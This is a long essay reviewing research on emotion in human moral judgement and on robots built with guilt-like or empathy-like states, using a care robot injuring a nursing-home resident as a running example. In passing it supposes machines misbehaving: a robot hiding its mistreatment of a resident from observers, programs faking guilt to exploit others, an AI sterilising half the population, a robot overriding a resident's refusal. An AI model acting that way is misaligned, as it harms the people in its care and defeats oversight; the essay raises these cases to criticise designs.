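A lesion study can show more about causes than a brain scan can, because the damage came before the judgements. Koenigs and colleagues conclude that emotion is necessary for normal judgement in a limited set of dilemmas. But "normal" here means similar to other people's judgements. A utilitarian, who thinks the right act is the one with the best consequences overall, would say the patients with brain damage gave the better answers. So the experiment does not show that people with less emotion are worse at telling right from wrong.

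The eight easy scenarios count against the idea that people reject harm only because the thought of it horrifies them. Independent raters found them about as emotional as the 13 hard ones, so if horror were the only reason, the patients should have approved of some of the easy ones too. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied instead on explicit norms they still knew, one against hurting people and another in favour of saving as many as possible. These norms agree about abandoning the baby but conflict about smothering it.

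Some further evidence suggests that emotion makes the difference in the hard cases. According to *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making*, healthy people whose skin responds more strongly to such dilemmas are less likely to approve of the harm, and the patients lack this response before they approve. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, tested patients with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory. These patients were more aroused than healthy people during the task and less often approved of harming one person to save others.

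Another result looks more like a moral mistake. Patients with ventromedial damage are more lenient than other people towards someone who tries to hurt a person and fails. Almost everyone thinks attempted poisoning is wrong even if the victim doesn't drink the poison. But it isn't clear that a lack of emotion causes this leniency. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* attributes it to the patients' difficulty in considering anything beyond what is immediately in front of them, including other people's intentions.

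It is also uncertain how much emotion these patients have lost. Schneider and Koenigs report that Vietnam veterans with this damage had lower rates of depression than other veterans. These veterans reported normal levels of fatigue and poor sleep but much less sadness, guilt and worthlessness. One experiment found that patients felt less regret after losing a gamble, but another found normal regret in patients whose damage did not extend to the neighbouring area to the side. In another study, patients responded normally when researchers tried to put them in different moods, and were more prone to negative emotion in general.

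Some of these patients are also quick to anger. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and neither gets anything if the other refuses. Patients turned down unfair offers more often than healthy people, although accepting would have left them better off. *The role of social cognition in decision making* points out that this is the opposite of the cool calculation they seem to show in the dilemmas, so a simple loss of emotion cannot explain both. The game was played for real money, but the dilemmas were hypothetical, so nobody knows whether the patients would actually push someone off a bridge.

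### Injury in childhood and in adulthood

EVR had more than thirty years to learn how to treat people before he was injured. People who suffer similar damage as small children often behave worse. A girl who was run over by a vehicle at fifteen months seemed to recover within days, but by age three she was largely indifferent to punishment. As a teenager she stole from her family, lied constantly and attacked people, and she never expressed remorse. A boy who had a frontal tumour removed at three months grew up to be a petty thief who threatened people and neglected his child. Both came from stable homes, and their siblings were well adjusted.

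Both also did badly on tests of moral reasoning, thinking about dilemmas mainly in terms of avoiding punishment, as ten-year-olds tend to. Patients injured as adults can usually still state the relevant norms and solve hypothetical social problems. They also steal and attack people much less often than these two did.

*Arrested development* (Taber-Thomas, Asp and colleagues, 2014) compared the moral judgements of people who had brain injuries early in life with those of people injured as adults. Those injured early were more likely than comparison participants to approve of breaking moral rules, or physically hurting someone, for their own benefit. Those injured as adults rejected such acts as often as comparison participants did.

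This contrast bears on whether people need emotion to learn morality or only to exercise it. An obvious reading is that children need emotional reactions to learn why hurting people matters, and that adults who have learned this can still make most of the same judgements after the reactions fade. Emotion may still matter for conduct, since patients like EVR can give sensible answers in a laboratory and then behave foolishly in daily life.

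However, these cases are rare, and no two injuries are alike. The damaged region also helps people learn from rewards and punishments of all kinds. The girl and the boy both failed to improve normally with practice on a puzzle that had nothing to do with morality. They may have learned little from being told off because they had trouble learning from any consequences. That would explain their behaviour even if children don't have to feel guilt or sympathy to understand right and wrong.

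### Greene's brain-imaging study

The distinction between personal and impersonal dilemmas comes from an earlier study by the philosopher and psychologist Joshua Greene and colleagues, *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* (2001). Greene wanted to know why most people would turn a runaway trolley towards one person to save five, but would not push a stranger off a footbridge to stop the trolley. He and his colleagues proposed that people answer differently because the thought of pushing someone arouses more emotion.

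Nine students took part in each of two experiments. They answered 60 questions in a scanner that tracks changes in blood flow as a sign of brain activity. Some questions were personal dilemmas, some were impersonal dilemmas, such as whether to keep the money in a lost wallet, and some were practical, such as which of two coupons to use in a shop. Personal dilemmas produced more activity in three areas that previous research had connected with emotion. They produced less activity in some areas connected with working memory, though only part of that result was replicated in the second experiment.

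This kind of scan can show which brain areas are active while people judge, but not whether that activity causes the judgement. Inferring emotion from location alone is also risky, because the same areas are active when people remember things or think about other minds. Greene and colleagues tested five people and found that reading emotional words did not noticeably activate these areas. They took this to mean that emotional vocabulary alone did not explain the response to the dilemmas, but the result is a little surprising if activity in these areas is supposed to indicate emotion. The scanner also could not produce usable images of the orbitofrontal cortex, which overlaps with the region damaged in patients like EVR.

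Greene and colleagues used response times as evidence about causes. Students who approved of a personal harm took longer to answer than those who rejected one, but there was no such difference for the other questions. We would expect this if the students who approved had to overcome an emotional reaction first.

The same result would also appear if some of the personal dilemmas were easy. Koenigs and colleagues, who used similar scenarios, found that nearly all healthy people rejected eight of the 21 personal harms, and answered those faster. Averaging quick refusals like these with the answers to hard dilemmas will make refusing look faster than approving, even if nobody is fighting an emotion. Greene and colleagues looked separately at dilemmas in which most people approved of the harm, such as smothering a crying baby to stop soldiers from finding a group in hiding, and these approvals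 were slow too. But that dilemma is much harder than most, which might be why people took a long time over it.

The study therefore gives modest support to the view that emotion affects some moral judgements. Greene and colleagues did not claim that emotion alone determines them, or that their results showed which answers are right. In a follow-up, *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment* (2004), they found that brain areas connected with abstract reasoning and self-control are also involved when people resolve difficult personal dilemmas. They concluded that reasoning and emotion sometimes compete.

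### Psychopathy

Psychopathy is a personality disorder that combines shallow emotions and a lack of empathy with impulsive and irresponsible behaviour. In 1995, the psychologist James Blair tested whether people with the disorder can tell moral rules from conventional ones. The test asks whether acts such as hitting someone or talking in class would still be wrong if the person in charge allowed them. Most people, including young children, say that hitting would still be wrong and talking would not. According to *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies*, Blair found that psychiatric patients legally classified as having psychopathic disorder struggled to make the distinction. This would fit Nichols's account of the distinction.

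In Blair's version, people judged each act separately, so an offender who wanted to seem reformed could call everything seriously wrong. To try to prevent this, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, told 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy that half of the acts on a list were moral violations and half were conventional, and asked them to sort the list. A prisoner's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he sorted the acts, and they concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

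In *Psychopaths and blame*, Neil Levy (2014) replies that the new version made the task too easy, because someone who knows that half the acts belong in each group can work out a lot from how other people talk, without seeing anything wrong with hurting anyone. Intelligence explained 54% of the variation in performance. Prisoners' total scores on the psychopathy checklist made no difference, but those who scored higher on its emotional part did worse. Levy thinks we should expect this if a lack of empathy is the problem.

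Levy is right that the study does not show that emotion is irrelevant. But his explanation also implies that an intelligent person can sort the acts quite well without much help from empathy. It is still disputed whether such a person is making moral judgements or reporting other people's, and a sorting task is unlikely to settle that. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an attempt to separate the two, in which some participants said whether they found an act acceptable and others said whether society would. The results suggested that people with stronger psychopathic traits differ both in their own standards and in their grasp of other people's.

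Psychopathy may affect what people would do more than what they think is right. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports a study of 102 students who were asked, for each moral dilemma, whether causing the harm was acceptable and whether they would do it. Students with more psychopathic traits, especially emotional ones, were more likely to say they would do it, but no more likely to call it acceptable. If this is right, a lack of emotion can weaken someone's motivation to act on their moral judgments without changing those judgments. However, the students only imagined what they would do, and few of them would have met a clinical standard for psychopathy. *Rational, emotional, or both?* found no relation between offenders' total psychopathy scores and their decisions in dilemmas, although particular traits were related to particular decisions.

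There is also evidence that psychopathic offenders care less about preventing harm and about fairness. In *Disparities in the moral intuitions of criminal offenders*, Aharoni, Antonenko and Kiehl (2011) gave 222 male offenders a questionnaire about their moral values, and those with higher psychopathy scores supported both values less.

These studies all compare people who already differ, so they cannot show that a lack of emotion caused their other differences. Psychopaths are also impulsive, and someone who acts before thinking may hurt people even if he feels as much as anyone else. Clinicians diagnose psychopathy partly by antisocial behaviour, so it is unsurprising that psychopaths behave badly. The studies of judgement avoid that circularity, but they have the most mixed results.

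### Kennett on autism

If psychopaths are bad because they lack empathy, other people who lack empathy should be bad too. The philosopher Jeanette Kennett argued that autistic people are a counterexample. *Moral Agency, Rules, and Temporality in People Who Are Diagnosed With Mild Forms of Autism* sets out her argument, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Psychopaths and autistic people both lack empathy in some way.
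2. Psychopaths are indifferent to other people's rights and needs, but autistic people typically care about doing the right thing.
3. Therefore, a lack of empathy does not by itself explain why psychopaths are amoral.
4. The moral concern of autistic people must come from something else, and the best candidate is reason.

Kennett's example is Jim Sinclair, an autistic person who saw someone sobbing. Most people would respond to the tears without thinking, but Sinclair had to work out what to do. Sinclair decided to touch her, and made a rule of comforting people this way when they cry.

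If even a few people had moral concern without any empathy, moral concern would not require empathy. But the claim that autistic people lack empathy is now hard to defend. *Moral foundations in autistic people and people with systemizing minds* describes research in which autistic people have, on average, more difficulty than others in working out what someone is thinking or feeling, but respond with as much emotion as other people, or more, once they know. Psychopaths tend to understand what others feel but respond with less emotion. This contrast may favour Aaltola's view that sharing feelings is the part of empathy that matters to morality.

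Sentimentalists have also used Sinclair's story to support their view. The rule describes how to comfort someone who is crying, but not why anyone should want to. If Sinclair was already worried about the woman, reason only supplied the method. Kennett can answer that a person might comfort someone out of duty, as Kant's grieving man did. The story doesn't show whether Sinclair acted from concern or duty, and most observations of autistic people helping others wouldn't show their motive either.

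When autistic people make the same moral judgements as other people, they may reach them differently. Patil, Melsbach and colleagues (2016), in *Divergent roles of autistic and alexithymic traits in utilitarian moral judgments*, gave autistic adults emotional dilemmas about harming one person for the greater good. Overall, the autistic adults answered as other people did, but this seemed to be because two tendencies cancelled out. Those with stronger autistic traits were less willing to cause the harm, apparently because the situation distressed them. Those with more alexithymia (difficulty identifying and describing one's own feelings, which is common among autistic people) were more willing, apparently because they felt less concern for the victim.

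So a normal verdict is not evidence that emotion played no part in it. But Patil and colleagues also found that their autistic participants used reasoning to stick firmly to norms against harm, and Kennett could cite this as support. She may be right that some people rely more on reason in their moral judgments than others do, but it doesn't follow that anyone relies on reason alone.

### Experiments with disgust

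Many researchers have randomly assigned people to smell something foul, usually to test whether people who feel disgusted for an irrelevant reason judge other people's behaviour more harshly. Random assignment, which is impossible with autism or brain injury, can show that the emotion caused any change in judgment. Several well-known experiments in the 2000s found such an effect, and sentimentalists often cited them.

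Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, combined 50 studies, including unpublished ones. On average, incidental disgust amplified moral judgement by only about a tenth of a standard deviation, and the effect was indistinguishable from zero after they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. They add that many of the experiments had flaws that would exaggerate the effect, so even the small figure is best read as an upper limit. They argue against strong claims that emotion causes moral judgement.

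Other experiments have also given the original idea little support. In *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016) had people judge offences with one hand in imitation vomit, ice water or room-temperature water. Those with a hand in ice water judged most severely, which suggests that discomfort might explain some of the effects previously attributed to disgust. In a second experiment, the vomit led people to recommend harsher punishment for offences against purity than for other offences, and the ice water did the opposite. In *Moral judgment modulation by disgust is bi-directionally moderated by individual sensitivity*, 51 people judged dilemmas after seeing something disgusting too briefly to notice it, and found harmful acts slightly *more* acceptable. The researchers had expected the reverse, and repeated the experiment with new participants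 to check the result.

Whether disgust makes moral judgements harsher is still an open question. Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini (2025), in *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality*, conclude from newer meta-analyses that it does. They also find that seeing something wrong makes people feel disgusted, a moderate effect of about half a standard deviation, so disgust could be a result of moral judgement rather than its source. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2022), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, combined data from over 72,000 people and found that those who are easily disgusted tend to judge more harshly, with a correlation of 0.23. But this accounts for only about 5% of the differences between people, and a strict upbringing might produce both traits.

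Even if these experiments clearly failed, that would not refute sentimentalism. They test whether a passing, irrelevant emotion can slightly change a moral judgement, and judgements could depend on emotion without being so easily changed. The dispositions that matter to Prinz are lasting ones, so he need not claim that theft will seem worse to someone sitting next to a dirty bin.

### From people to machines

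All of these people have emotions. The patients with brain injuries get angry at unfair offers, and some of them feel regret. Psychopaths have shallow emotions, and many autistic people are strongly affected by other people's distress. The volunteers with their hands in ice water had ordinary emotions and an added unpleasant sensation. They all also have desires and bodies that get hungry and hurt. A care robot without emotions would differ from any of them far more than they differ from each other.

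This is a problem for both sides. Patients with ventromedial damage had decades of normal emotional life in which to learn what matters, and they have not lost all of it. The fact that they judge most cases correctly, such as when they are asked about abandoning a baby, is therefore not evidence for the rationalist that a robot which had never felt anything could learn to judge as they do.

Even if human moral judgement needs emotion, a machine's might not, which is a separate problem for the view that emotion is necessary. Human judgement might go wrong without emotion because human brains rely on it to do a certain job, such as marking an option as bad before there is time to think it through. A robot might do that job some other way, but the care robot's makers would still need to show that it can.

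The human studies also provide very little evidence about feeling as opposed to function. In the card game, researchers measured sweat, and Damasio's group allowed that the bodily signals might guide people who were not aware of them. If patients make poor decisions because they lack such signals, the robot would need a state that does what those signals do. That is an argument for functional emotion, but it gives no reason to think the state must also feel like something.

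Although robots have no emotional upbringing, the childhood injuries may be less worrying for machines than they seem. The girl who was run over at fifteen months did not respond to correction, while engineers can often correct a robot even if it feels nothing about being corrected. The childhood cases don't show whether a corrected robot would learn that hurting people matters or only learn to avoid the kinds of hurt its makers thought to include.

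The comparison with psychopaths is also weak because they have motives that the care robot lacks. A psychopath may cheat or attack people because he wants money, excitement or revenge, and little in his emotional life holds him back. If the robot keeps lifting a woman who has told it to stop, it isn't because it lacks the feelings to resist a temptation.

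## Robots and software agents built with moral emotions

Some researchers have designed machines with a state that works like guilt or compassion to find out whether the machines would behave better, which studies of people cannot show. Most of these designs date from before 2025, and many have run only in simulation. Useful points of comparison are what the emotion variable is, what raises or lowers it, and what the machine then does differently.

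### Arkin's guilt component

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, received US Army funding to develop software that would keep armed robots within the laws of war. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012) describes two parts of this software. One, an "ethical governor", uses only rules to check each attack before the robot carries it out. In one simulation, the governor stops a drone from attacking enemy soldiers at a funeral because the cemetery counts as a protected cultural landmark.

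The other part, the "ethical adaptor", deals with attacks that pass the check but still go wrong. It keeps a running total called guilt. After each attack, the robot compares the damage it did with the damage it predicted, and guilt goes up if the actual damage exceeds the prediction by more than a set margin. Criticism from human operators also raises it. Guilt goes down during a mission only if an operator steps in.

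The robot's weapons fall into groups, each with its own guilt threshold. The most destructive weapons have the lowest thresholds. When guilt passes a group's threshold, the robot can no longer use those weapons for the rest of the mission. When guilt reaches its maximum, the robot can't use any weapons, but it can still do jobs such as reconnaissance. Operators can override these restrictions if they explicitly accept responsibility.

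Arkin and his colleagues calculate how much guilt to add with a formula adapted from a psychological model of how likely a person is to feel guilty in a given situation. The robot scores how bad the outcome was, subtracts a threshold set at the start of the mission, and multiplies the result by a factor that is smaller for more important missions. In their example, each civilian death scores 1. If civilian deaths exceed what the target's importance allowed, the score rises by another 50 for each level by which the robot underestimated them. Excess damage to buildings adds 25 per level underestimated. Any death on the robot's own side sets guilt to the maximum.

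Suppose the robot drops a guided bomb, expecting to harm no civilians, but kills two and badly damages a building. The mission is of medium importance, so the factor is 0.75, and the starting threshold is zero. The robot adds 0.75 × (2 + 50 + 25) = 57.75 to its guilt, out of a maximum of 100. These figures are from Arkin and colleagues, who call them arbitrary. The rest of this example uses invented figures. If the robot loses its bombs at 50, its missiles at 80 and its gun at 100, it now has to use missiles. If its next attack unexpectedly kills one civilian and damages another building, it adds 0.75 × (1 + 50 + 25) = 57, which brings the total to 114.75, and the robot can no longer fire.

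The guilt variable mostly measures how badly the robot misjudged the damage. If the robot killed twenty civilians on the medium mission, exactly as it had predicted and as the target's importance allowed, it would add at most 15 to its guilt. The mission's importance also affects the result. In a mission of high importance the factor is 0.5, so the first attack would add only 38.5 and the robot would keep its bombs, even though it had killed the same two people. Measuring misjudgment is sensible, since a robot that keeps misjudging the damage shouldn't be armed, but renaming the variable "unreliability" wouldn't change the robot's behavior. Arkin and colleagues say in a footnote that "guilt" refers only to the value of the variable and does not imply that the robot experiences anything.

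The component also does less than human guilt usually does. The robot does not apologise, make amends or work out what it did wrong. Arkin and colleagues planned a review after each mission that could lead to new prohibitions, but had not built it. They ran the adaptor only in simulation, as a proof of concept.

In the short statement *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin hoped to extend the work to emotions such as compassion and empathy, for robots that look after children or elderly people. The guilt rule would transfer badly. After tearing the woman's tendon, the care robot would lose permission to lift, and she would get pressure sores unless somebody else lifted her. The military design can treat holding fire as the safe option, but a nursing home has no equivalent. We want a nurse who feels guilty about hurting a patient to lift more carefully next time rather than stop lifting.

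### Permissible behaviour and moral interaction

Gomila and Amengual (2012), in *Moral Emotions for Autonomous Agents*, distinguish two engineering problems. One is keeping a machine's behaviour within what is permissible. The other is giving it the abilities it would need to engage in moral interaction, and they think only a machine with these abilities would be morally autonomous. They use Arkin's design to illustrate the limits of addressing only the first problem.

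For the second, they argue that a machine needs some motivation of its own. It could then appraise events by how they affect it, and moral emotions might develop from those appraisals. Arkin's robot has no such motivation. If the care robot had his guilt component, the daughter could complain to the manager, who could enter a criticism that raised the robot's guilt. The robot would then be responding to blame in a thin sense, but it would respond the same way if the complaint were malicious or about a different robot. A nurse blamed by mistake could say that she wasn't on duty that day.

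Arkin might reply that a weapon doesn't need to take part in moral interaction, and that a robot that argued about blame could be harder to control. Gomila and Amengual acknowledge that predictability is in tension with autonomy. Their distinction is therefore a weak objection to Arkin's component as a safety device, though it does count against describing the component as a step towards a robot that others could hold to account.

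### Seven competences for an intrinsically moral robot

In *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents*, Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016) describe how a robot might acquire its own values. They think rules like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics are a poor basis for morality, because to follow them a robot would need to understand them fully, reason perfectly and perceive every situation accurately. They want robots to learn right and wrong from their own experience instead.

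Their basic test case has three parties. The robot watches one agent hit another, who cries out in pain. At a minimum, they say, the robot should feel something appropriate, such as anger or compassion, because it has seen that someone is hurt and who did it. This should move it to reproach the attacker and perhaps get in the way. They list seven competences that it would need:

1. It has internal values that come from its own body. Engineers can give a robot a simple "physiology" of variables it has to regulate, along with simulated hormones.
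2. It develops its moral principles gradually by dealing with people and things, somewhat as a child does.
3. It has social emotions, such as shame, that work in much the same way as its other emotions.
4. It learns emotional responses by watching how others react to one another.
5. It understands causation and responsibility, so it can tell who did what to whom.
6. It learns what its actions lead to and can anticipate the consequences.
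7. It works out what others are trying to do, and whether it would be helping or hindering them.

For the third competence, they borrow a model from the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls, in which an emotional state consists of four numbers, one each for hope, fear, frustration and relief. Hope is the expectation of something good, and fear is the expectation of something bad. Hope turns into frustration when the good thing doesn't happen, and fear turns into relief when the bad thing doesn't happen. The overall value of the state is hope plus relief, minus fear and frustration. A similar sum gives the robot's arousal, which can determine how attentive it is.

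In an example with invented numbers, the care robot starts the lift with a hope of 0.6 that the woman will be comfortable in her chair and a fear of 0.3 that she will be hurt, so its state has a value of 0.3. If she reaches the chair unhurt, the fear becomes relief and the value rises to 0.9. If it becomes clear halfway that she won't be comfortable, and she might still be hurt, the hope becomes frustration and the value falls to −0.9. A robot that learns to avoid such drops would have a reason to lift differently.

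Balkenius and colleagues treat shame as the social version of fear, an expectation of blame or ridicule, and pride as the social version of hope. But the robot could then reduce its shame by making sure nobody sees it treat the woman badly, rather than by treating her well. Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2023), in *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt*, mention a common view in psychology that shame makes people want to hide and guilt makes them want to repair the damage. If so, a care robot needs guilt more than shame.

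Robots that learn their values from the people around them could also learn bad ones. In a nursing home where the staff ignore crying, a robot could learn that crying doesn't matter. Balkenius and colleagues expect robots with different histories to end up with different values, and see this as a chance to compare moral principles by experiment. This makes sense in a laboratory, but the manager of a nursing home would want to know what values a robot had learned before letting it lift anyone.

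### Robots that can come to harm

Antonio Damasio, who had earlier proposed the somatic marker hypothesis, and Kingson Man put more weight on the body in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019). They start from homeostasis, the process by which living things keep their internal conditions within the limits they need to survive. Most machines have nothing at stake in what they do. Man and Damasio propose using soft materials and rich sensing to build robots that have to look after themselves, and suggest that such machines might have something equivalent to feelings.

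*Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) surveyed 52 papers on emotion in agents that learn by trial and error to maximize reward. In some of this work emotions come from homeostasis, and in some from appraisal. With homeostasis, the reward for a thing can depend on the agent's internal state, so food is worth more when the agent's sugar level is low. A simple version of this is easy to program, and few people would think that a few lines of such code can suffer. Man and Damasio's proposal depends on whether a real body that can break makes the difference, and some critics think that only a living body could.

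Looking after itself does not make a robot care about anyone else. *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023), by Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues, argues that work on artificial empathy has concentrated on understanding and displaying emotions, and that its neglect of affect could produce sociopathic machines. The paper proposes combining vulnerability with empathy, so that an artificial agent can be harmed itself and is also affected by harm to others. In the care robot, the woman's pain might disturb the same internal variables as a strain on the robot's own joints.

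This would help with the robot that reads emotions only to exploit them, because hurting a resident would now be bad for the robot too. But the robot could also protect itself by turning its microphone away from her or avoiding the residents who are in most pain. Human carers who find other people's distress unbearable sometimes do the same. If the robot's own joints were at risk, it might also put them before the residents. It would therefore still need a goal about the residents, and once it had one, it is less clear how much its own vulnerability would add. If the proposal worked, the robot would also be able to suffer, which was Scheutz's worry.

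Some people who want empathetic machines don't think the machines have to share people's feelings. In *Cross Fertilizing Empathy from Brain to Machine as a Value Alignment Strategy*, Gonier, Adduci and LoCascio (2021) claim that "all machines by default are psychopaths". They imagine an AI system that prevents human extinction by releasing a virus that sterilises half the population. They suggest that most people would judge this by imagining its effect on themselves and those close to them, without any theory of autonomy. But they consider it crucial "at the very least" that a machine accurately understands how its actions affect people's emotions. A machine might also reject the virus just because nobody had agreed to it.

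### Moral Coppélia

*Moral Coppélia*, by Pontier, Widdershoven and colleagues, describes a program of the same name that combines moral reasoning with emotion. The reasoning part has four goals taken from medical ethics, listed here in order of importance: respecting autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and being just. For each possible action, the program multiplies the weight of each goal by its estimate of how far the action would serve that goal, then adds up the results.

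Here is how it might compare stopping the lift with carrying on. All the numbers are invented.

| Goal | Weight | Stopping serves it | Carrying on serves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respecting autonomy | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Avoiding harm | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Doing good | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Being just | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Weighted total** | | **1.76** | **1.02** |

The program would choose to stop. But it also has a theory of autonomy, which defines autonomy as a person's freedom from interference multiplied by her ability to make a considered choice. That ability is the product of how well informed she is, how well her mind works and how far she has reflected. If the woman has severe dementia and scores zero on reflection, her autonomy is zero whatever the robot does. Without the first row, stopping scores 0.86 and carrying on scores 0.92, so the robot would keep lifting her even though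 she was telling it to stop.

The program's emotional part might prevent this. It has levels of "involvement" and "distance", roughly how far it is drawn to someone or put off by them, and it generates emotions such as hope, joy and anger from how its goals are going. It favors actions that are about as positive or negative as its involvement and distance. Because the two totals are so close, a robot strongly involved with the woman might stop, while one put off by her might be more inclined to carry on. The designers could also solve the problem without emotion, by changing the formula so that a refusal always carries some weight in the decision.

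Pontier and colleagues tested the program on the responses of 153 people in an experiment on criminal decisions. They fitted it to half of the data and used it to predict the other half. The full version, which combined reasoning, emotion and personality traits such as honesty, predicted the decisions better than any of these did alone. Splitting the data was sensible because a model with more adjustable parts usually gets a closer fit to the data it was adjusted to, even if the extra parts are useless.

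The test supports the view that emotion affects what people decide, but predicting criminal decisions well does not make a program more moral. Pontier and colleagues say that the reasoning part alone could already decide medical dilemmas as professional ethicists do. They added emotion largely to explain why other people often decide differently. Moral Coppélia therefore gives some evidence that a machine needs a model of emotion to predict human choices, but if anything suggests that a machine can reach respectable verdicts without one.

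### Guilt in simulated populations

*Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2017) studies whether guilt would spread in a population of selfish agents who play the prisoner's dilemma. In a simple version of this game, each of two players can pay 1 to give the other 2. If both pay, each gains 1, and if neither pays, they get nothing. But each player does better by keeping their money, which is called defecting, whatever the other does. In the simulations, agents play ten rounds with one another and tend to copy the strategies of agents who earn more.

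Guilt in these simulations is a counter that goes up by one whenever an agent takes an action it classes as wrong. When the counter reaches the agent's threshold, the agent can lower it by apologising or punishing itself, which reduces its earnings. Most of the analysis compares agents that become guilty after a single defection with agents that never do. The guilt-prone strategy of most interest defects in the first round, gives up some earnings to reduce its guilt, and cooperates from then on.

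In Pereira and colleagues' model, agents that felt guilty no matter how the other player behaved did badly. They began cooperating after one round, and players without guilt then exploited them for the other nine. Defectors took over at every penalty for guilt that the researchers show. But when agents felt guilty only if the other player had cooperated or had also shown guilt, this "social" guilt spread at a moderate penalty, and cooperation could thrive.

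Cimpeanu and colleagues later worked out the conditions with an additional cost, since it takes some effort to find out whether another player feels guilty. Let *b* be the benefit of receiving cooperation, *c* the cost of giving it, *g* the cost of guilt, *s* the cost of being social and *n* the number of rounds. In a large population where everyone plays everyone, the socially guilt-prone agents who reform have the advantage:

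- over agents who defect and never feel guilty, if *g* + (*n* + 1)*s* < (*n* − 1)(*b* − *c*);
- over agents who feel social guilt but keep defecting, if *g* + *s* > *c*;
- over agents who feel guilty regardless of the other player but keep defecting, if (*n* − 1)*g* − *s* > (*n* − 1)*c*.

Strategy A has the advantage over strategy B if a single newcomer using A is more likely to take over a population using B than a single newcomer using B is to take over a population using A.

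With a benefit of 2, a cost of 1, ten rounds and no social cost, all three conditions hold if the cost of guilt is between 1 and 9. The upper limit is 9 because two guilt-prone agents get nothing in the first round, incur the cost of guilt, and then gain 1 in each of the other nine rounds. If guilt costs less than the 1 an agent saves by defecting, the agent does better to keep defecting and put up with the guilt. A social cost narrows the range. With a social cost of 0.5, the cost of guilt has to be between about 1.06 and 3.5, and with a social cost above 0.72, no cost of guilt meets all three conditions.

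Even within this range, guilt can undermine itself if it lowers an agent's payoff more than cooperating does. Agents who always cooperate then have the advantage over guilt-prone ones, because they never incur the guilt penalty. But they are easy to exploit, so defectors can return. When everyone could meet everyone, social guilt did best when it lowered payoffs about as much as cooperating did.

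Cimpeanu and colleagues also put the agents in networks where each could play only with its neighbours. One network was a grid of 900 agents with four neighbours each, and the others had 1,000 agents, a few of which had very many connections. Guilt-prone agents formed clusters that protected them from defectors, and even agents whose guilt did not depend on the other player could survive. On the grid, however, when the benefit of cooperation was 4 instead of 2, agents who always cooperated and never felt guilty dominated under a wide range of conditions. They did not need guilt to sustain cooperation because living among other cooperators protected them enough.

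It is debatable whether the simulations contain guilt at all. O'Connor points out in *Guilt, Games, and Evolution* that these games explicitly represent only players, strategies and payoffs, not emotions. An agent that deducted a penalty from its own payoff after defecting, under the same conditions, would score exactly the same as a "guilty" one. Pereira and colleagues say they treat emotions as abstract strategies, without a body or subjective experience. The simulations can support the idea that guilt evolved because it helps people cooperate, but only by showing that something with the same drawbacks and effects as guilt could have spread.

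*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) suggests that designers might include guilt in future artificial moral agents to improve cooperation. Guilt might be useful in programs that bargain with one another for different owners, since each could gain by cheating. It is less relevant to the care robot, which gains nothing by hurting the woman unless its makers have rewarded it for keeping to the schedule, in which case they could simply change the reward.

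Faked guilt is also a problem. Pereira and colleagues assume that an apology is an honest signal of guilt, and none of the six strategies that Cimpeanu and colleagues compare involves showing guilt without taking the penalty for it. A program that could do so would get guilt-prone agents to cooperate and then exploit them. Designers would therefore need to ensure that the other program actually lost something through guilt. They could do this with a deposit that it lost when it cheated, though there would then be no need to call this guilt.

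### Comparing machines with and without emotion

More recent designs tend to use emotion variables for other purposes. In the systems that Li and colleagues reviewed in 2025, these variables help determine what a machine remembers, where it directs attention and which task it does first. One system, NEMO, is meant for robots that work with people in fields such as health care and education. Part of its planner reorders the robot's tasks according to the robot's emotional state. A care robot could use a similar mechanism to set the schedule aside when the woman cried out, but its designers would have to decide that her cry mattered.

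Researchers have compared some of these systems with versions that lack emotion. A memory network that stored an emotional tone with each item scored 51.1% on one dataset and 89.3% on another, compared with 46.1% and 80.0% for the ordinary version. Researchers could test the care robot in the same way, by counting how often it hurt residents with the guilt variable switched on and off. If it hurt them less often with the variable on, that would show that something like guilt can improve a robot's conduct, but not that the robot needed guilt, because a limit on the force of its arms might have worked just as well. A fair test would compare guilt with the best alternative the engineers could think of.

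Such a test is only possible if engineers can switch the emotion off. They could do this with Arkin's guilt component, which is separate and affects only the weapons. But *On the need of integrating emotions in robotic architectures* summarizes a 2017 argument by the neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa that designers should merge emotion with every part of a robot's system rather than add it as a separate component. That is closer to how emotion works in people. The woman's cry would then affect what the robot looked at, what it remembered and how it moved, and removing the emotion might stop the robot from working at all. Language models present a related difficulty because nobody designed their emotion-like states, so researchers have to find those states before they can change them.

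## Experiments on how people judge emotional and unemotional robots

The woman in the nursing home and her daughter cannot see whether the care robot has a guilt variable, so they have to go by what it does, how it looks and sounds, and what the home's brochure claims about it. Several researchers have varied these outward signs of emotion to see whether people then think that a robot knows right from wrong, deserves blame, or should not be harmed.

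### Agency and experience

Much of this research starts from a survey that the psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner published in 2007. They found that people judge minds along two dimensions. Agency is the ability to think, plan and pursue goals. Experience is the ability to feel emotions such as joy and bodily states such as hunger. People tend to credit robots with more agency than experience.

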